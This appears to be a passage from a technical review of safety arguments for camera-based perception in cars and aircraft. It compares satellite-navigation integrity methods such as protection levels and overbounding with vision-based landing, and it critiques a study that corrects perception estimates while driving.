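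Later work has mostly specified where independence is plausible. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) points out that sensors with overlapping views are redundant but not independent if the car needs all of them to build one picture of the road. It recommends separate channels, each able to drive the car safely by itself. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts independence for some weather effects, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while radar still measures distance. It finds exceptions in software faults, which can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and in calibration faults, which shift the measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy.

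It is also unclear how often joint sensing failures cause accidents. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) notes that not every perception error leads to a collision and that the relation between the two had been studied too little. A joint failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of perception-related accidents, but the gap between the two rates is unknown.

### Satellite navigation as a precedent

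Aviation has relied on a combined argument for satellite navigation for more than twenty years. The receiver calculates the aircraft's position and a protection level, a distance the position error should exceed only with a very small probability. The approach procedure has an alert limit, the largest error at which the aircraft is still safely clear of the ground and obstacles. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the crew may not use the system for that approach.

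The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. For approaches guided down to 200 feet, the vertical alert limit is typically 35 m and the integrity risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. In the terms used for cameras, the alert limit is the error the loop tolerates, and the protection level is a statistical envelope that the receiver recalculates during flight.

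No one can observe enough approaches to plot the error distribution out to probabilities of 10⁻⁷, so engineers use overbounding. They choose a normal distribution wide enough that, for every error size that matters, the probability of a larger error is at least as high as under the true distribution. If its standard deviation is 3 m and half of the integrity risk is allocated to vertical errors, the protection level is 5.33 × 3, or 16 m, because a normal error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁷. The position error is a weighted sum of the errors in the distances to several satellites, and under technical conditions such as independence and symmetry, an overbound for each satellite gives an overbound for the sum. Engineers account for satellite faults in separate terms, each with an assumed rate and a probability that monitoring misses the fault.

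The same method fails for the small car. If most of its one-in-a-thousand errors beyond 0.3 m are close to 1.2 m, a normal overbound needs a standard deviation of at least 0.36 m, since only 0.1% of a normal distribution lies beyond 3.29 standard deviations. The protection level for 10⁻⁷ is then 1.94 m, which exceeds the largest error the module can make. It is also more than twice the 0.9 m that the lane allows, so the car would never be permitted to use its camera.

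Satellite navigation avoids this problem because engineers understand the physical causes of most of its errors. Clock drift, orbit errors and atmospheric delays change in known ways, and engineers can study each separately over many years. Ground stations at surveyed positions measure these errors continuously, so the system can warn every aircraft in the region within seconds. A receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs, so a single faulty signal is inconsistent with the rest. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation can also break off the approach.

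An aircraft that lands using a camera meets the last condition, because it can also go around. It partly meets the redundancy condition. An image of a runway contains many more points than the software needs to calculate a position, so a wrong location for one corner will disagree with the others. But all the points come from one image and usually one network. Glare can affect them together, and markings repainted in a consistent pattern produce no disagreement. The aircraft has no counterpart to the ground stations, because the error depends on the view through its own windscreen. Engineers also lack a physical theory of how a network's errors are distributed that they could use to extrapolate to 10⁻⁷.

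Published results on vision-based landing are far from this level. Li and colleagues' 30 safe landings could not rule out a failure rate of 9.5%, and showing a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ from landings alone would take about 15 million landings without a failure. Peper and colleagues suggest camera-based landing of a fixed-wing aircraft as a future application of their method, but the number of cells in their models grows quickly with each added state variable.

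### Correcting estimates while driving

The crew uses a protection level to decide when to stop trusting the system. Miao and colleagues instead try to keep driving safely with an estimate that may be wrong. Their controller acts on the riskiest of a set of states that could have produced the current estimate. Their work on correcting perception was in circulation by 2024 and appeared online in September 2026.

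The proof that this keeps the car safe assumes that the true state is always in the set and that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car in front, since braking hard enough for a gap of 10 m is also enough for 20 m, but it is doubtful for the position in the lane. If the set runs from 0.8 m left of centre to 0.7 m right, the riskiest state is on the left, so the controller steers right, which is dangerous if the car is really on the right.

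The experiment covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real perception module, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45, which were in rain and fog, safe. In the logs of the remaining 12, Miao and colleagues found times when the true state was outside the set, so the premise of their theorem was false.

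That explanation is correct but probably incomplete. On test data, the set did not contain the true state 8.8% of the time, so unless these misses were concentrated in a few scenarios, they must also have occurred in many of the 33 successful runs. Whether a run succeeds seems to depend on the controller as well.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
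| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception module and correction method, on the same roads and in the same weather. The kinematic controller may have tolerated misses that the others didn't, or it may have kept the car in states where the network missed less often. To distinguish these explanations, Miao and colleagues would have to report how often and for how long the set missed the true state in each of the 45 runs. They could then estimate ε by calibrating the size of the set on whole runs with each controller.
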